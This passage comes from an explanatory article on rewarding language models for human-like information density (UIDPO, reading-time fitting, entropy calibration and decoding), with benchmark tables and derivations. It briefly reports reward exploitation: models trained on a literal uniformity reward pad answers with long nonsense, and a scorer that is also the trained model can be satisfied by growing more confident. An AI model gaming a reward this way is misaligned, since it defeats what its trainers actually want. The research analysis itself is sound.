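The two terms have opposite signs, so an answer gets a higher reward for a wide overall range and a lower one for sharp local bends. Training widens the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers until it exceeds a set margin. A literal UID reward would penalise both terms. The table compares the two rewards on three short profiles, with $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, the value that worked best.

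| Surprisals | $U_{\text{global}}$ | $U_{\text{local}}$ | UIDPO reward | Literal UID reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 | 1.41 | 5 | −3.40 | −4.10 |

A perfectly uniform text, the ideal under UID, gets a lower UIDPO reward than a steady climb.

Li and Xu take this combination from Gwak and colleagues' finding that correct reasoning traces are smooth from step to step but uneven overall. Gwak and colleagues measured the average entropy of whole reasoning steps, while UIDPO applies the idea to single tokens in ordinary answers. Li and Xu also note that information density in human text can jump at topic boundaries, but their local term penalises such jumps, including the sharp rise in surprisal that Tsipidi and colleagues found at the start of each new discourse unit.

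They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 60,000 pairs of its own answers. A reward model, rather than people, chose the preferred answer in each pair. Other language models then judged the results on three benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates against GPT-4, adjusted for length.

| | Before | SimPO | UIDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 | 26.0 | 51.9 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, judged by Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8 | 60.8 | 63.2 |
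| Arena-Hard (win rate) | 40.8 | 66.6 | 62.7 |
| MT-Bench (0 to 10) | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7.5 |

Li and Xu put the error on AlpacaEval 2 at about 2.5 points either way, so the two methods are roughly tied there, and which one scores higher depends on the judge. The clearest difference is on Arena-Hard, where SimPO is ahead and the reported intervals come close but don't overlap. Both methods improve greatly on the original model.

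With $\alpha$ at 0.25, the literal UID reward lowered Llama 3's score on the Llama-judged benchmark from 45.8 to 21.0. It raised Mistral 7B's score from 19.2 to 31.3, but the average answer nearly doubled in length, to 2,895 tokens. When the reward depended only on a low standard deviation, Mistral's answers grew to 7,221 tokens and its score dropped to 5.4. Li and Xu's explanation is that long nonsense is an easy way to lower the standard deviation.

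UIDPO's performance comes mostly from its local term. With that term alone, Llama scored 59.9, and adding the global term at its best weight raised this by only 3.3 points. The local term measures smoothness, but it may partly reflect probability. Halving every surprisal in an answer also halves the local term, even though the text stays the same. Some of UIDPO's success could therefore come from making preferred answers more probable than rejected ones, which SimPO does directly.

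This problem arises because the model being trained also scores the text. Its probabilities can become smoother while the reader's experience of the text stays the same. At the extreme, a model that assigns probability 1 to every token it writes has a flat profile, even if its text is full of terms the reader has never seen.

### What happened to "that"?

Li and Xu also tested whether UIDPO brings a model closer to the human use of optional "that". They took 4,817 clauses from recorded American telephone conversations and used the model's own probabilities to label "that" in each clause as necessary if it would smooth the profile and redundant if not. They counted the model as correct if it gave "that" a higher probability than the clause's first word when "that" was necessary, and a lower one when it was redundant.

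UIDPO was correct for 1,021 clauses, SimPO for 960 and the original model for 843. But what counts as correct also changed from model to model:

| | Original | SimPO | UIDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses where "that" is "necessary" | 681 | 798 | 867 |
| Clauses where the model prefers "that" | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| "Necessary" clauses correct | 73% | 77% | 78% |
| "Redundant" clauses correct | 8.6% | 8.7% | 8.9% |

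All three models preferred "that" equally often. Most of UIDPO's gain comes from having more clauses where "that" counts as necessary based on its own probabilities, because a model that nearly always prefers "that" gets most of those clauses right.

The test doesn't use the speakers' actual choices, although the data include them. Speakers said "that" in 962 of the 4,817 clauses, or 20 percent. The models' 89 percent is not directly comparable, because it comes from comparing "that" with one particular next word, and a clause without "that" could begin in many ways. A better test would check whether each model gives "that" a higher probability in the places where speakers used it. Li and Xu's additional statistics put UIDPO between the original model and SimPO in its overall tendency to produce "that", but they acknowledge that these figures don't show whether a model distinguishes the contexts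 that call for it.

### Training on reading times

Researchers can fit a model's probabilities to human readers first, rather than rely on the model's own. Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) did this with three sizes of GPT-2 in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*. They used eye-tracking data from people reading newspaper articles (the Dundee corpus), short passages of fiction and non-fiction (Provo), and Wikipedia sentences and film reviews (ZuCo).

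At each training step, the method computes the model's surprisal for a batch of words. It then finds the linear regression that best predicts reading times from surprisal, word frequency and word length. The reward is the negative of the error that remains:

$$r(\theta) = -\min_{b}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\text{time}_n - \mathbf{x}_n(\theta)\cdot b\right)^2$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_n(\theta)$ holds the three predictors for word $n$, and $b$ holds their weights. The best weights have an exact formula, so training can adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ directly to shrink the error. Some runs also used a KL penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2.

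After training, the models' surprisal generally predicted reading times better, including on texts from the other collections. The fit improved by 2 to 81 percent, but these figures are optimistic because they use the best point reached during training. The models' perplexity also rose, and they became slightly worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A stronger KL penalty reduced both the gain in fit and the rise in perplexity.

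Kiegeland and colleagues then had the models continue news articles, to test whether fitting the models to human readers would also make them spread surprisal more evenly in their own writing. The table gives the results for the largest model. Before this training, its surprisal variance was 6.69 and its share of distinct words was 84.8 percent.

| Training data | Variance, no penalty | Variance, with penalty | Distinct words, no penalty | Distinct words, with penalty |
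|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | 10.17 | 8.05 | 67.1% | 82.4% |
| Provo | 11.27 | 5.14 | 68.9% | 76.8% |
| ZuCo | 13.85 | 5.61 | 84.6% | 81.1% |

Across the three model sizes, variance rose in all nine cases without the penalty and fell in eight of nine with it. Kiegeland and colleagues cautiously suggest that fitting models to readers might encourage them to spread information evenly. However, all nine penalised models also repeated words more, and repeated words tend to be predictable. Lower variance would not necessarily make the text more human-like either, since human text is usually less even than machine text by this measure.

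The training never rewarded better writing, so it is not surprising that the writing didn't clearly improve. A model fitted to human readers may be more useful as a scorer. If Li and Xu's reward used that model's surprisals, the model in training could no longer earn reward just by becoming more confident and would have to change its text.

### Calibration without a higher log loss

Lower temperatures and instruction tuning usually reduce entropy but increase log loss on human text. Cao and colleagues prove that, in principle, entropy can be reduced without increasing log loss.

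The idea comes from earlier work by Braverman and colleagues, who applied temperature to whole texts instead of single tokens. Each text's probability $p(y)$ becomes $p(y)^{1+\alpha}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities of all texts sum to one. The log loss on human text is then

$$L(\alpha) = (1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\,(-\log p(Y)) + \log Z(\alpha)$$

At the value of $\alpha$ that minimises this, the derivative is zero, which gives

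$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\,(-\log p(Y)) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{adjusted model}}\,(-\log p(Y))$$

Human text and the adjusted model's text therefore have the same average surprisal under the original model. Multiplying both averages by $1+\alpha$ and adding $\log Z$ turns the human-text average into the adjusted model's log loss and the model-text average into its entropy, so the log loss equals the entropy. The log loss can't be higher than the original model's, because $\alpha = 0$ would have left the model unchanged.

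The difficulty is that $Z$ is a sum over every possible text. Cao and colleagues replace it with an adjustment to each token, based on the entropy of what would follow:

$$p_\alpha(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto \exp\left[(1+\alpha_t)\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \alpha_t\,H(\text{rest of text} \mid y_{\le t})\right]$$

In the earlier example, "Sure" leads to a single text and "Well" leads to one of four, so the future entropy is zero after "Sure" and $\log 4$ after "Well". With $\alpha = 1$, the formula gives "Sure" a weight of 1/4 and "Well" a weight of 1/16. The probability of "Sure" therefore rises to 80 percent, exactly as it did when we squared the probabilities of whole answers.

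The procedure works backwards from the last token. At each position, it picks the $\alpha$ that gives the lowest log loss, trains a predictor of the entropy still to come, and moves one position earlier. The theorem assumes that some training method can learn to predict future entropy on new texts with an average error of at most $\delta$. Under that assumption, the final log loss is no higher than the original, and the total calibration error over $T$ tokens is at most about $2T\delta$, plus a small term for imperfect optimisation. If $\delta$ is 0.01 nats, the bound is about 0.02 nats per token.

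The procedure needs a separate predictor for every combination of position and candidate token. For 1,000-token texts and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would be 100 million predictors. Each needs its own training data, which the model must generate by writing many continuations of many openings. Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical, but offer it as evidence that the trade-off isn't inevitable.

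Looking only a few tokens ahead takes much less computation. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, look four tokens ahead, use a single $\alpha$, and rule out most candidates before computing their future entropy. With GPT-5 as the judge, their method won 58 percent of story comparisons against a standard truncation rule, while top-p won 51 percent and locally typical sampling won 43 percent. Their method also had the highest accuracy on school mathematics, at 85 percent, compared with 79 percent for always picking the most likely token.

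The value of $\alpha$ can be negative, and a negative value favours openings that leave more choice. The method could therefore raise the entropy of a tuned model as well as lower that of a base model. However, Ahmed and Singh allow $\alpha$ to be set from a larger model's output instead of human text, and a sampler set that way would match the larger model rather than human text.

### Does a matching statistic help readers?

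A model's text can match the human average information rate and still be bad. Suppose a tuned model's text averages 1 nat per token and human text averages 2.5. Replacing one token in ten with a random token that has a surprisal of 16 nats raises the average to 2.5, even without counting any increase in the surprisal of later tokens. Calibration alone doesn't ensure good text either. A model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability is perfectly calibrated, because its entropy equals its log loss, but it writes gibberish. Cao and colleagues' guarantee is stronger than calibration alone because it also keeps log loss from rising.

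The experiments give little reason to think that matching a statistic of human text improves text for people. When people rated the texts, those with quite different profiles scored almost the same. UIDPO and the four-token method produced larger gains, but language models judged them, and neither study tested whether people understood the text better or read it faster.

Human profiles may have their shape partly because writers try to help readers, for example by adding "that" before an unexpected clause. A model that learned to help readers this way might end up with a more human profile as a side effect. Training on the profile itself doesn't specifically reward helping readers.
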